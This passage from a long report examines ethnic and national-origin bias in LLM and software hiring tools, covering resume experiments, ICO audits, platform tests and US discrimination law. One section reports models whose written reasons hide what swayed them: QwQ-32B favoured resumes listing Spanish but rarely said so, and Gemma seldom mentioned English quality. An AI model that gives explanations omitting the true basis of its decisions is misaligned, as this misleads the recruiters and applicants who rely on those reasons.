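| 50 in other occupations | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| All 100 | 63% | 60% | 59% | 58% |

Chinese markers had an average advantage of about five points over Indian markers, and Caucasian markers had an advantage of only about two. On average, every group beat the neutral resume, which left the section out, so Malay and Indian markers still helped applicants, but less than the other markers did.

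In the scoring test, the groups reached the top mark for only about 30% of the jobs on average, although all the resumes for a job had the same qualifications. In the average model, the best and worst groups were 6.3 percentage points apart. A gap of a given size matters more to applicants when top marks are rare. Mistral Small gave the average group a top mark for 67.2% of jobs, with a gap of 8.5 points, while Qwen3-8B did so for 11.1% of jobs, with a gap of 3.6 points. If an employer interviewed only the top scorers, the worst group's selection rate would be about 0.88 times the best group's with Mistral and between 0.69 and 0.75 times with Qwen. Qwen would therefore fail the four-fifths rule and Mistral would pass, although Mistral's gap is more than twice as wide.

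The models ranked the groups in largely the same order. Chinese men ranked first on average in both tests, Indian applicants came last in the head-to-head test, and Malay women came last in the scoring test. But the size of the gap varied a lot between models, and newer models weren't reliably fairer. Averaged over both tests, the gap was 3.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10.1 points for the later Gemini 3 Pro.

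When the prompt also required a short explanation before the verdict, the average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the head-to-head test and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring test. These rises are too small and uneven to show that explanations cause bias. In the head-to-head test, the gap narrowed for nine models and widened for the other nine.

### When only the language differs

Membership in a robotics club might be evidence of an applicant's skills, so Tan and colleagues also ran a test in which only the languages line differed. They used 98 of the jobs and four of the models. The Chinese version, which listed Mandarin, had the highest win rate with all four models.

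The gap between the most and least successful languages was 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini and 0.8 points for Mistral Small. GPT-5 mini chose the Chinese version over the neutral resume 89.0% of the time, and chose even the least successful version 75.7% of the time. It evidently favored resumes that listed an extra language, especially Mandarin. The number of languages doesn't explain the preference for Mandarin, since the Caucasian versions usually listed two European languages besides English and most of the Chinese versions listed only Mandarin.

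### Objections to the Singapore experiment

The models may favor Mandarin speakers because Mandarin is a useful skill. Tan and colleagues reply that they excluded postings with a language requirement, and that the groups ranked in much the same order in male-dominated, female-dominated and other occupations. Neither point rules out this explanation. Nearly three quarters of Singaporeans are Chinese, so an account manager or a waiter who speaks Mandarin may be more useful than one who doesn't, even if the posting doesn't require it. Sorting jobs by the gender of their usual workers doesn't separate those where Mandarin helps from those where it doesn't. Comparing customer-facing jobs with back-office ones would be a better test. The language experiment shows that the models favor Mandarin over Malay and Tamil, but not whether they do so because of its usefulness or the people who speak it.

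Tan and colleagues accept that the markers are also stereotypes. They present the experiment as a stress test, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about rates of discrimination in real hiring. Their reviewers judged 88.8% of the resumes realistic, but most of the reviewers were Chinese professionals the team reached through a public-sector organisation.

Another objection is that the neutral resume had no section on languages and interests, so a model might prefer the marked version merely because it looks more complete. Tan and colleagues left the section out because almost any activity they could have listed has some social association. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao added a version whose extra section contained no ethnic markers. When models had to choose between a resume with an extra section and one without, they picked the one with the section 64.8% of the time if it was unmarked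 and between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time if it had ethnic markers. Completeness could therefore explain much of why every group in Singapore won more than half its comparisons, but it doesn't explain the gaps between the groups, since their resumes all had the section.

Chen and Xiao also found that forcing a choice can create a gap. When models had to choose between a minority applicant and an Anglo one, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, and the models mostly chose whichever resume came first. When the prompt allowed ties, the gap disappeared, and seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time. These findings don't directly undermine the Singapore result, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and swapped the order.

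In a separate scoring test, any shared penalty for minority applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. But Chen and Xiao's applicants met all the mandatory requirements, and most of the models shortlisted everyone. The applicants in Singapore had deliberate weaknesses, so the models may have been more likely to use other details to choose between them. If so, signs of origin would affect borderline applicants most, but neither team tested this.

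### Indian and British interviews

Researchers can use transcripts to look for an effect of the language itself. For *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues recorded online interviews with 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. They replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate the transcripts on a five-point scale. Both models rated the Indian transcripts lower on hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Median scores were 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK and Ireland group. Gemini's ratings for self-promotion did not differ significantly between the groups.

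The two groups were different people giving different answers, so this is not a paired test. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older. Older people have more work experience to talk about, and the largest gap was in the storytelling score, which measures how well someone recounts a past event. The transcripts came from speech-recognition software, which makes more mistakes with some accents. The researchers checked 30% of the transcripts and found that most errors involved names, which they had masked anyway.

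The team tested whether style explained the gap using a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability with vocabulary, sentence length, readability and confident or hesitant phrasing held constant. Transcripts with more varied vocabulary scored lower on self-promotion and storytelling. Hesitant phrases such as "maybe" made no significant difference.

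Rao and colleagues also report that longer sentences and easier language both lowered scores, and suggest that this may penalise the long, formal sentences of Indian academic English. Their figures don't support the part about long sentences. They measured readability with a standard formula:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

In the hireability model, each extra word per sentence lowers the score by 0.014, and each extra point of reading ease lowers it by 0.016. But an extra word per sentence also reduces reading ease by about one point under the reading-ease formula, which raises the score by 0.016. The two effects nearly cancel, as they do for the other three ratings, leaving a preference for longer words. Adding 0.1 syllables per word raises the predicted hireability score by about 0.14.

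The team ran a paired test on names, using 50 of the Indian transcripts. They inserted names that signalled a gender, a northern or southern Indian origin, and an upper or lower caste, which gave eight versions of each transcript. GPT-4o's scores showed no significant effect of region or caste, and the small effects of gender disappeared in a stricter comparison. The experiment didn't compare Indian names with British ones, so it can't rule out a penalty that applies to all Indian names.

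### Hesitant, confident and non-native wording

In other experiments, LLMs marked down hesitant answers. For *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues wrote two answers to each of 100 interview questions. Both had the same content, but one was full of hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven LLMs gave the hedged answers an average of 2.610 out of 5 and the confident ones 3.276, so the hedged answers scored 20% lower. The figure in the paper's summary is 25.6%, which is close to the difference divided by the lower score instead of the higher one.

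The team treats hedging as a sign of gender, but the link is weak in the figures they cite, where female interviewees used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men used 20.3. The link to first language is less direct. Linguists have found that native and second-language writers express certainty differently, so a penalty for hedging could affect one group more than the other, but nobody in these experiments measured whether it does.

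*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of native-sounding and confident wording separately, though on scientific papers and not job applications. An LLM rewrote 504 papers in four styles, using phrasing typical of native writers, non-native writers, confident authors and hesitant authors. All versions were grammatical and kept the same scientific content. Six LLMs then reviewed them. None significantly preferred native to non-native phrasing, but all six preferred confident to hesitant phrasing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version, and 2.8% only in their hesitant one.

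The non-native versions had a narrower vocabulary but no mistakes, so the experiment did not test the effect of missing articles or wrong prepositions. The result also depended on the instructions. When the team told three of the models to give substantial weight to style and presentation, all three preferred the native versions, GPT-5.5 by almost seven to one. An employer who asks an LLM to grade "communication skills" in cover letters might get the same effect.

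The closest evidence on actual errors in English comes from loan applications. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) compared applications in flawless English with versions that had the same financial details but were full of grammatical mistakes. Three of the seven models approved the flawless versions more often, by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points. When Gemma 3 12B's decision differed between the two versions, its explanation mentioned the quality of the English only 1% of the time.

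### Spanish on the resume

Arcuschin and colleagues built a system that looks for such hidden influences automatically. One LLM reads a few resumes and suggests features that might sway a decision, and a second writes versions with and without each feature. The model under test then decides whether to interview each applicant, and a third LLM checks whether the model's written reasons mention the feature. The team counted an influence as hidden if the reasons mentioned it in at most 30% of the decisions that changed.

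Spanish was one of the features it found. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose to interview applicants 4.0 percentage points more often when their resumes mentioned Spanish, across 1,175 pairs of resumes. The job was in technology, and the posting didn't ask for any language. The model mentioned Spanish in its reasons for only 11.8% of the decisions that changed. A further test suggested that it was responding to ethnic or cultural associations as well as to the value of speaking several languages.

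The paper's example is one of the minority of cases where the model's reasons mention the added language. Without Spanish, the model rejected an applicant, Aisha Williams, for lacking direct IT experience. With Spanish added, it approved her, praised her "bilingualism" and data skills, and no longer counted her lack of IT experience against her. Anyone who read only one of the two explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

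The effect here favoured the applicant and was hidden in only one model. In the other six, Spanish appeared in the stated reasons too often for its influence to count as hidden. An open preference for Spanish can still disadvantage people who don't speak it, but a recruiter who reads the explanation can object.

### Names and dialect in newer models

Early experiments on race found more bias than recent ones. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that LLMs suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. According to a summary by Keita and colleagues, telling the models to be fair hid the prejudice without removing it. Also in 2024, An and colleagues found that LLMs writing hiring emails accepted White applicants more often than Hispanic ones, although the rates varied with the wording of the prompt. That same year, Gaebler and colleagues found only moderate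 differences by race and gender when LLMs assessed applicants for teaching jobs.

The racial bias in tests with American names has since reversed. Gao and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 or later, and none significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given the number of tests. OpenAI's models favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed almost no gap in 2026. Arcuschin and colleagues used a different method and mostly different models, and every hidden racial bias they found also favoured the minority group.

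Gao and colleagues think that the later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model behaves, caused the change. If they are right, developers may have corrected for the American comparisons that researchers test most often, but not for others. That would help explain why models from 2025 ranked Malay and Indian markers below Chinese ones in Singapore, but no one has tested the explanation. Keita and colleagues included Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions of their resumes, with a matching language. The models recognised these groups almost perfectly, but the differences in estimated salary between groups were less consistent across models than the gap between men and women.

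Newer models may still be biased against dialect despite these results. Gao and colleagues changed only names, and a model could treat Black names well while marking down African American English. The experiments on hedging show that models still respond to style.

### Human recruiters

Human recruiters also discriminate, so they are not a neutral standard for judging LLMs. A 2021 review by Quillian and Midtbøen, cited by Keita and colleagues, covers more than 140 studies in 30 countries in which researchers sent employers matched fictional applications. It found widespread discrimination by race and ethnicity that has changed little over time. Other field experiments found discrimination against Arab applicants and against applicants from countries with large Muslim populations. In an American experiment with 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by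 2.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5's gap is the same size in points, but a gap in points matters more when few applicants get a reply. In a 2004 study, a gap of 3.2 points meant that White names received 50% more callbacks.

Employers also respond to foreign experience and weak language skills. In a 2011 field experiment by Oreopoulos, work experience abroad lowered callbacks. Carlsson, Eriksson and Rooth found that weak Swedish roughly halved interview invitations, a larger relative penalty than most of the LLM experiments found for any cue. Part of that penalty may be fair, since some jobs need good Swedish. In the field experiment on writing software for jobseekers, employers hired more of the people who received the help, which suggests that improving the text helps.

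Field experiments record what real employers did, while most tests of LLMs record the answer to a prompt that a researcher wrote, with no vacancy to fill and no recruiter to overrule it. The two kinds of evidence also suggest different advice for applicants. Some members of minorities remove ethnic clubs and societies from their resumes, which makes sense if a prejudiced recruiter will read them. But in the Singapore head-to-head test, an applicant who deleted the whole activities section would on average have lost to applicants from every group, including the Malay and Indian ones. In the Australian test with forced choices, filling the section with activities that didn't signal ethnicity worked best.

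## What audits and investigations found in hiring tools in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly wrote the prompts and resumes themselves. There is much less evidence about the products employers use. It comes mainly from an official inquiry in the 1980s, audits that software vendors agreed to, and tests that a campaign group ran from outside. The inquiry and the audits both found software that estimated applicants' ethnic origin, usually from their names, and used the estimate.

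### St George's Hospital Medical School

An early case comes from student admissions, where the task closely resembles resume screening. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to choose which applicants to interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected about three quarters of its applicants on their written applications alone. Franglen, who also assessed applications, wanted to save time and make the decisions more consistent.

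He studied how he and his colleagues graded applications, then wrote a program that reproduced their choices. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reports that he kept modifying the program until 1979, when its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

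The national application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It then classified applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". According to Spectrum, a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and being a woman took off three on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this in November 1986 through what amounted to a paired test. He recalls in *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020) that he passed an office where an administrator was entering applications and noticed that the screen asked for gender and ethnicity. He asked the administrator to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian. The score was 19, which meant an interview. When they changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score became 37, which meant rejection. Lower scores were better in his account, whereas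 Spectrum describes points taken off. The sizes agree, since the 18-point difference equals the 15 points for a non-European name plus the three for being a woman.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. About 70% of interviewees received offers, so these refusals could have meant about 40 fewer offers a year for those applicants, or a smaller loss if most of them were borderline candidates. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations and had revised its procedures, according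 to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988).

Administrators had concluded from the program's close agreement with the panel that it could replace human selectors, but such agreement only shows that a program repeats past decisions, including any prejudice in them. Lowry and Macpherson stress that this program added no new bias. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools, and 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

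Medical school selection also seems to have depended on names. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, researchers followed 6,901 people who applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990. With education and some other factors held constant, applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of getting a place, by a factor of 1.46. Whether someone's surname was European was a better guide to the outcome than their ethnicity, which suggests selectors were responding to the name itself.

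Several people at St George's had known about the rules. According to Collier, a committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When the administrator raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential. The commission recommended that the national form include a question on racial origin, because without it nobody could compare acceptance rates between groups. Vendors of hiring software now face the same problem, and some guess which group each applicant belongs to.

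### Vendors that estimate ethnicity

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools with the companies' consent. The auditors read policies and design documents, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and checked records. The tools searched databases for potential candidates, scored resumes and written answers, or assessed interviews, often from transcripts. The auditors left out generative AI, so the results don't cover employers who ask a chatbot to judge applicants.

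The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes several vendors that predicted candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from the name and sometimes from other parts of the profile or application. Some used the predictions to check their own tools for bias by comparing selection rates between groups, in many cases with the four-fifths rule.

The ICO judged vendors' estimates of ethnicity too inaccurate for checking hiring tools for bias. The vendors could estimate ethnicity only in broad categories, such as white, black and Asian, and generally couldn't show that the results were reliable enough. Few had properly assessed the risk that their checks would miss real bias.

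For example, suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Asian applicants apply, and a tool shortlists 200 of the first group and 120 of the second. The selection-rate ratio is 0.6, well below the warning level of 0.8. Now suppose the vendor guesses ethnicity from names and mislabels 30% of each group as the other, with errors unrelated to who was shortlisted. The group labelled white then contains 140 + 36 = 176 shortlisted people, and the group labelled Asian contains 84 + 60 = 144. The ratio becomes 0.82, and the tool passes. With 10% errors the ratio would be 0.67, still below the warning level. The check is therefore reliable only if the error rate is low, and vendors generally couldn't establish what theirs was.

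Broad categories hide differences between the groups they combine, even when every person is classified correctly. In the Singapore experiment, resumes with Chinese markers did better than those with Indian markers, but bias monitoring with a single "Asian" category would average the two. Monitoring by national origin would need much finer categories than these vendors could estimate, and the ICO notes that small groups would also contain too few people to measure bias well.

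Other vendors tried to remove demographic details and proxies from the text instead of using such estimates. In experiments, models recovered ethnicity from a languages line or a hobby, which suggests that removing every proxy is hard.

The ICO also lists search tools that use predicted gender, ethnicity or age to find candidates who may increase a workforce's diversity. In one case study, a company had built a large database of profiles from job networking sites and data vendors. It inferred gender and ethnicity from names and other profile information, and let recruiters filter groups in or out of the list of suggested candidates. Recruiters could therefore use a filter for widening a shortlist to exclude everyone of a given ethnicity. The company relied on an outside organisation to test the search tool for bias, and that organisation had used only artificial data.

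The ICO considered the filter unlikely to be fair or to have a lawful basis. It took a similar view of the estimates, because deliberately inferred ethnicity has the same extra legal protection as self-reported ethnicity. Some vendors had not identified the legal grounds they needed, and candidates often did not know that a label existed. One vendor that scored written interview answers also inferred candidates' demographics from their names. Its privacy policy referred candidates to the employers' policies, which referred them back to the vendor's.

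The vendors accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations in full and the rest in part. The ICO (2024) said in its press release that it had told the vendors to collect accurate information directly from candidates, and had confirmed that they carried out its recommendations. According to the audit report, which is more cautious, the ICO followed up with certain organisations that had significant problems outstanding, and these had done work towards the changes. The ICO named none of the companies, so a recruiter can't use the report to find out whether a particular product estimated ethnicity.

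The auditors also gave vendors 42 optional suggestions, which the ICO later released with some passages blacked out. One was to reconsider keeping all candidate data indefinitely for developing and testing models, partly because the inferred characteristics in it might be wrong. If that data is kept, a wrong guess about someone's ethnicity could affect a later version of the tool.

None of the ICO's examples of estimated ethnicity involves grammar or writing style. Besides names, the ICO mentions "elements of their candidate profile or application" as a source, which could include wording but better fits details such as a school or birthplace. Some tools did evaluate the language, tone and content of video interviews, but they did so to predict personality. Such a tool could mark applicants down for their national variety of English without estimating their origin.

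### Employers in 2026

The ICO's March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers that use such tools, held between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many employers are probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, even where they believe it only supports a recruiter. The conflict between human review and saving time was clearest when employers rejected people. One company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places, and having someone properly review every rejection would remove much of the time saved.

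Employers mainly used the tools early in hiring, to score resumes, written answers and interview transcripts, the texts most likely to carry signs of national origin. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, many employers hadn't fully assessed whether the results were biased. One used a chat-based assessment that rated candidates green, amber or red. It didn't track how often recruiters offered jobs to candidates rated red, so it couldn't tell how many suitable people the tool had marked down.

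Most of the tools asked candidates an optional demographic question at the end, and employers used the answers only to monitor bias, according to the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*. The ICO had recommended this approach in 2024 instead of guessing candidates' demographics. Practice may have improved, but the 2024 audits covered vendors and the 2026 report covered employers who volunteered, so the two can't show a trend. However, people who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer an optional question.

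European regulators plan to look at the same practices next. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its joint enforcement work in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. The authorities will examine, among other things, whether human review is genuine.

### Applicants who hide where they are

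Employers in the ICO's 2026 report openly screened out some foreign applicants with a yes-or-no question about their right to work in the UK. The question concerns legal status, not national origin.

Applicants can lie when they answer the question. US prosecutors have brought cases over North Korean IT workers who got remote jobs at American companies under other people's identities. These cases give employers a reason to look for applicants who hide their location, and checking writing style might seem an obvious way to find them.

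Inferring applicants' first language from their writing would be a poor way to find North Koreans using false identities, because such applicants are rare. If there were 10 among 10,000 applicants, a tool with the same error rates for Korean as the fine-tuned Qwen3 model had on recent abstracts would also flag about 1,600 other people. Even a tool that recognised Korean speakers perfectly would flag honest applicants from South Korea and Korean immigrants who have lived in the United States for decades. An impostor could also have a chatbot rewrite the cover letter. Checking identity documents and the location of the applicant's computer would test for fraud directly, without treating a first language as evidence of it.

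### Privacy International's tests of two platforms

In January and February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International used free trial accounts to test two hiring platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It checked whether the same resume always gets the same score and whether an AI-written resume gets a higher one, and published its report, *Humanless Resources*, that July. The team didn't vary any sign of origin.

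According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), two staff members acted as candidates, one for a legal officer job and the other for a technologist job. The team created ten identical postings for each job. Each person wrote a short, truthful resume and sent it to all ten postings, then did the same with a resume written by ChatGPT.

On Talenteria, the same legal officer resume scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the same technologist resume between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal's scores varied less, with eight of the ten technologist applications receiving a match of 28%. When the team gave identical scripted answers in Talenteria's video interviews with an AI interviewer, scores for the legal officer job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

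Differences of this size can decide whether someone gets an interview. When the team set Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6, two of the ten identical legal officer applications fell below the cutoff. The sorting was also unreliable, at least in the trial version. Two technologist applications that scored 2.83 went into the reject folder, while others with the same score did not.

Random variation isn't discrimination, since it can affect anyone, but it makes discrimination harder to detect. The highest and lowest of ten scores are typically about three standard deviations apart, so the legal officer scores suggest a standard deviation of about 0.56. To have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of size d at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need to submit each version of a resume about n times, where

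n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.56² / d²

For a penalty of 0.2 points, n is about 120. Someone who submitted just one resume with an Indian university and one with a British university would learn almost nothing.

A penalty that small could still matter. If an applicant's scores average 6.5 with the same spread, and the employer rejects everyone below 6, about 19% of such applicants would fail. If a sign of origin lowered the average to 6.3, about 30% would fail, although a recruiter looking at individual scores would see only the usual variation.

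The AI-written resumes scored higher on both platforms. For the technologist job, Talenteria gave them 4.57 in every case but one, and the exception, at 4.4, still beat the human-written version's best score. Manatal gave the same AI-written technologist resume 55% on one try and 78% on another. The AI-written resumes did well despite obvious gaps, such as a placeholder where the degree should have been.

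ChatGPT had received the full text of the job posting, so its resumes probably repeated many of the posting's words. Talenteria's reply, *Annex A* (2026), gives this explanation and denies that the software deliberately favours AI writing. The company accepts that scores may vary somewhat, but says human reviewers also judge the same resume differently. It has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family, changed how it scores resumes, and let recruiters override a score. Manatal did not respond.

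The tests can't show whether chatbot polishing helps people who write in a second language, because the two versions differed in much more than polish. The AI-written resumes also repeated the posting and left out the names of the candidates' universities and employers, which are among the clearest signs of origin. Their higher scores may have come from the added keywords, the missing names, or both. Separating these effects would require changing one at a time.

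The team came closest to testing a sign of origin when they added a requirement to the job criteria in Manatal for proficiency in "Chinese, English, Arabic, Russian, French, or Spanish". The legal officer's match rose from 60% to 70%, although the resume listed no languages, and Manatal gave no reason. A resume written in English may have been enough to meet the requirement. The test would have been more informative about origin if the team had asked for Arabic alone and compared resumes that listed Arabic with ones that didn't.

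Manatal's "candidate enrichment" feature also adds public social media data to applicants' profiles. Posts often reveal a person's birthplace, as the experiments on Reddit comments showed, so the feature could add signs of origin that an applicant had kept off the resume. Privacy International didn't test whether these signs affected the applicant's score.

### What an auditor or an outside tester can see

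The Commission for Racial Equality could prove discrimination at St George's because the program contained an explicit numerical rule. A vendor that stores estimated ethnicity in a database leaves similar evidence, which the ICO's auditors found by reading documents and questioning staff. Those methods are much less likely to reveal that an LLM responds to signs of origin if it does so without producing a label. The auditors also reviewed vendors' bias tests, which could miss the effect if the ethnic labels were wrong or too broad.

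Because the audits require consent, a vendor whose product is built around a prohibited filter has little reason to agree to one, so the tools that the ICO saw may be better than average. Its report refers to "several" vendors that estimated characteristics, which is too vague to convert into a share of the market.

Privacy International did not need a vendor's agreement, and its method would work for national origin with small changes. A tester could submit each version of a resume in a paired test a hundred or more times. But a trial account may not behave like the version a large employer has configured, and results may soon be out of date because Talenteria releases an update about once a month. An outside tester also can't see whether recruiters follow the scores.

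Employers hold the missing records of who applied, what score each person got and who was hired. Few of the employers in the ICO's 2026 report regularly reviewed outcomes for bias, and the ICO didn't examine outcomes itself. Courts can order companies to hand over such records, which is one reason to watch the lawsuits against Workday, a large maker of hiring software.

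## When using inferred origin counts as unlawful discrimination

Discrimination law mostly regulates how an employer uses an applicant's origin, not whether software can infer it. An employer that rejects everyone labeled "probable origin: India" breaks the law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The law is less settled on software that outputs no label but gives lower scores to people whose writing shows signs of a foreign origin. In the United States, the federal government and many states are in dispute over disparate impact, the rule that would cover such software.

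### What national origin covers in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it does not define national origin. According to Hinshaw's summary, the EEOC's 2016 guidance on the term covers birthplace, ancestry and the "physical, cultural, or linguistic characteristics" of a national origin group.

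The EEOC's definition of national origin discrimination also covers perceived origin, so it would protect a Turkish applicant whom a manager rejected because software had wrongly labelled them Spanish. Courts may not accept such a claim. According to Employer Law Report (2016), few courts had accepted claims based on perceived origin by then, and none in Ohio had.

Title VII does not prohibit discrimination based on citizenship alone. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled against a Mexican citizen whom a Texas company had refused to hire because she wasn't a U.S. citizen. More than 96% of the workers at its San Antonio division had Mexican ancestry, so the rule was clearly not excluding people of Mexican origin. The Court added that a citizenship rule is illegal if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A separate immigration statute restricts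 hiring discrimination based on citizenship status.

### When an employer may demand good English

According to Law and the Workplace (2016), an employer can take an accent into account only if the job requires effective spoken English and the accent materially interferes with the person's ability to communicate in it. An employer can require fluent English only for jobs that need it. Open Legal Blog Archive (2017) lists what the EEOC accepts as evidence of interference, such as documented mistakes at work caused by difficulty understanding the person, or assessments from several credible people who know both the person and the job.

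A hiring tool has no such evidence about an applicant who hasn't started work. It bases its "communication" score on a letter or an interview transcript. If speech-recognition software mishears an applicant with a Nigerian accent, the transcript may look incoherent even though a human interviewer would have understood every word. The EEOC's test would give the employer little support for holding the software's error against the applicant.

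A written-English score is easier to defend for a copywriter than for a warehouse worker. Even for a copywriter, penalizing errors a customer would notice is easier to defend than penalizing phrasing that is correct but unusual, such as "preponed".

### Three tools under Title VII

If a tool outputs an origin label, a recruiter who filters on it commits disparate treatment. Anyone who obtained the records could prove this fairly easily, as with the explicit rule at St George's. Good intentions are no defence, so the UK search tool whose filter was meant to widen shortlists would be risky in the United States whichever group a recruiter selected. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a particular national origin but none for race, so filtering on "Japanese" and filtering on "Asian" have different legal consequences.

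It is less clear whether an employer breaks the law by storing a label that nobody uses. Title VII also prohibits classifying applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of their national origin. An unused label might not do that, but a rejected applicant's lawyer would ask why the employer stored it.

**A tool that silently marks down non-native phrasing.** Nobody decided to penalise a national origin group here, so disparate treatment would be hard to prove unless the vendor had noticed the penalty and kept it because of whom it hurt. Disparate impact fits better. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps in the statute:

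1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Step one, showing a disparity between national origin groups, is difficult because non-native speakers are not a national origin group. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of applicants whose phrasing it treats as native and 15% of the others, a ratio of 0.5. If it treats the phrasing of half the applicants from India as native, it shortlists 22.5% of Indian applicants. Compared with a group whose members all pass as native, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. If it treats the phrasing of 70% of Indian applicants as native, the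 ratio is 0.85, which is above the threshold even though the penalty for non-native phrasing is the same.

At step three, the applicant could point to the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in which LLMs preferred native phrasing in scientific papers only after the team told them to give weight to style. Deleting such an instruction from a hiring tool's prompt would cost nothing, but the applicant would still have to show that the tool chose equally good workers without it.

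A hiring tool can favour applicants who write like the posting's author. A manager in a firm founded by Indian engineers might ask, in Indian English, for "freshers" with good "10+2" marks. A program that ranks resumes by similarity to the posting would rank applicants who use the same words higher, whatever their skills. If the manager chose the words to attract Indians, this is disparate treatment. Otherwise the question is disparate impact, and the employer's defence covers only the matches that are job related, such as "receivables" appearing in both texts, which usually excludes matches on city.

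Applicants normally have to identify which part of a hiring process caused the harm. Title VII makes an exception when the parts can't be separated for analysis, and that exception could plausibly cover an embedding that turns a whole resume into one vector.

Opposite preferences cancelled out in the Singapore matching experiments. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a test that screens out one group along the way. That case concerned a single promotion process, but its reasoning makes a balanced company-wide average a weak defence to a claim about one job.

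Fixing the ranking also carries legal risk. Choosing equal numbers from each country would be disparate treatment, and Title VII separately prohibits adjusting the scores of employment-related tests by national origin. Reducing the weight of a word such as "Shanghai" for every applicant is safer because it treats them all the same way, but the Justice Department now regards even neutral measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance.

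### The dispute over disparate impact

The disparate impact doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a company required a high school diploma or a test score for jobs that needed neither. The Supreme Court held the requirement illegal because it excluded Black workers, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

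President Trump's executive order of April 23, 2025, sought to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House argues in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) that the doctrine forces employers to rebalance outcomes by race. According to the National Association of Realtors, the order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and told the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state laws. The EEOC stopped investigating charges based only on disparate impact on September 30, 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*.

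In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate impact doctrine was constitutional as the EEOC had applied it. The Office of Legal Counsel answered on June 9 that it was not. The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears being sued over the difference will be tempted to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The office reasons that because government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so either. To keep Title VII constitutional, the office reads disparate impact as a way of detecting hidden intent, and concludes that a practice is illegal only if the circumstances suggest a significant likelihood of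 intentional discrimination.

The office then adds three limits, which would change how the phrasing tool fares:

| Step | What the applicant or employer must show, on the office's reading | Effect on a claim about the phrasing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The applicant must give facts from the first filing onwards showing that this practice caused the gap | Applicants rarely know which tool scored them, or how |
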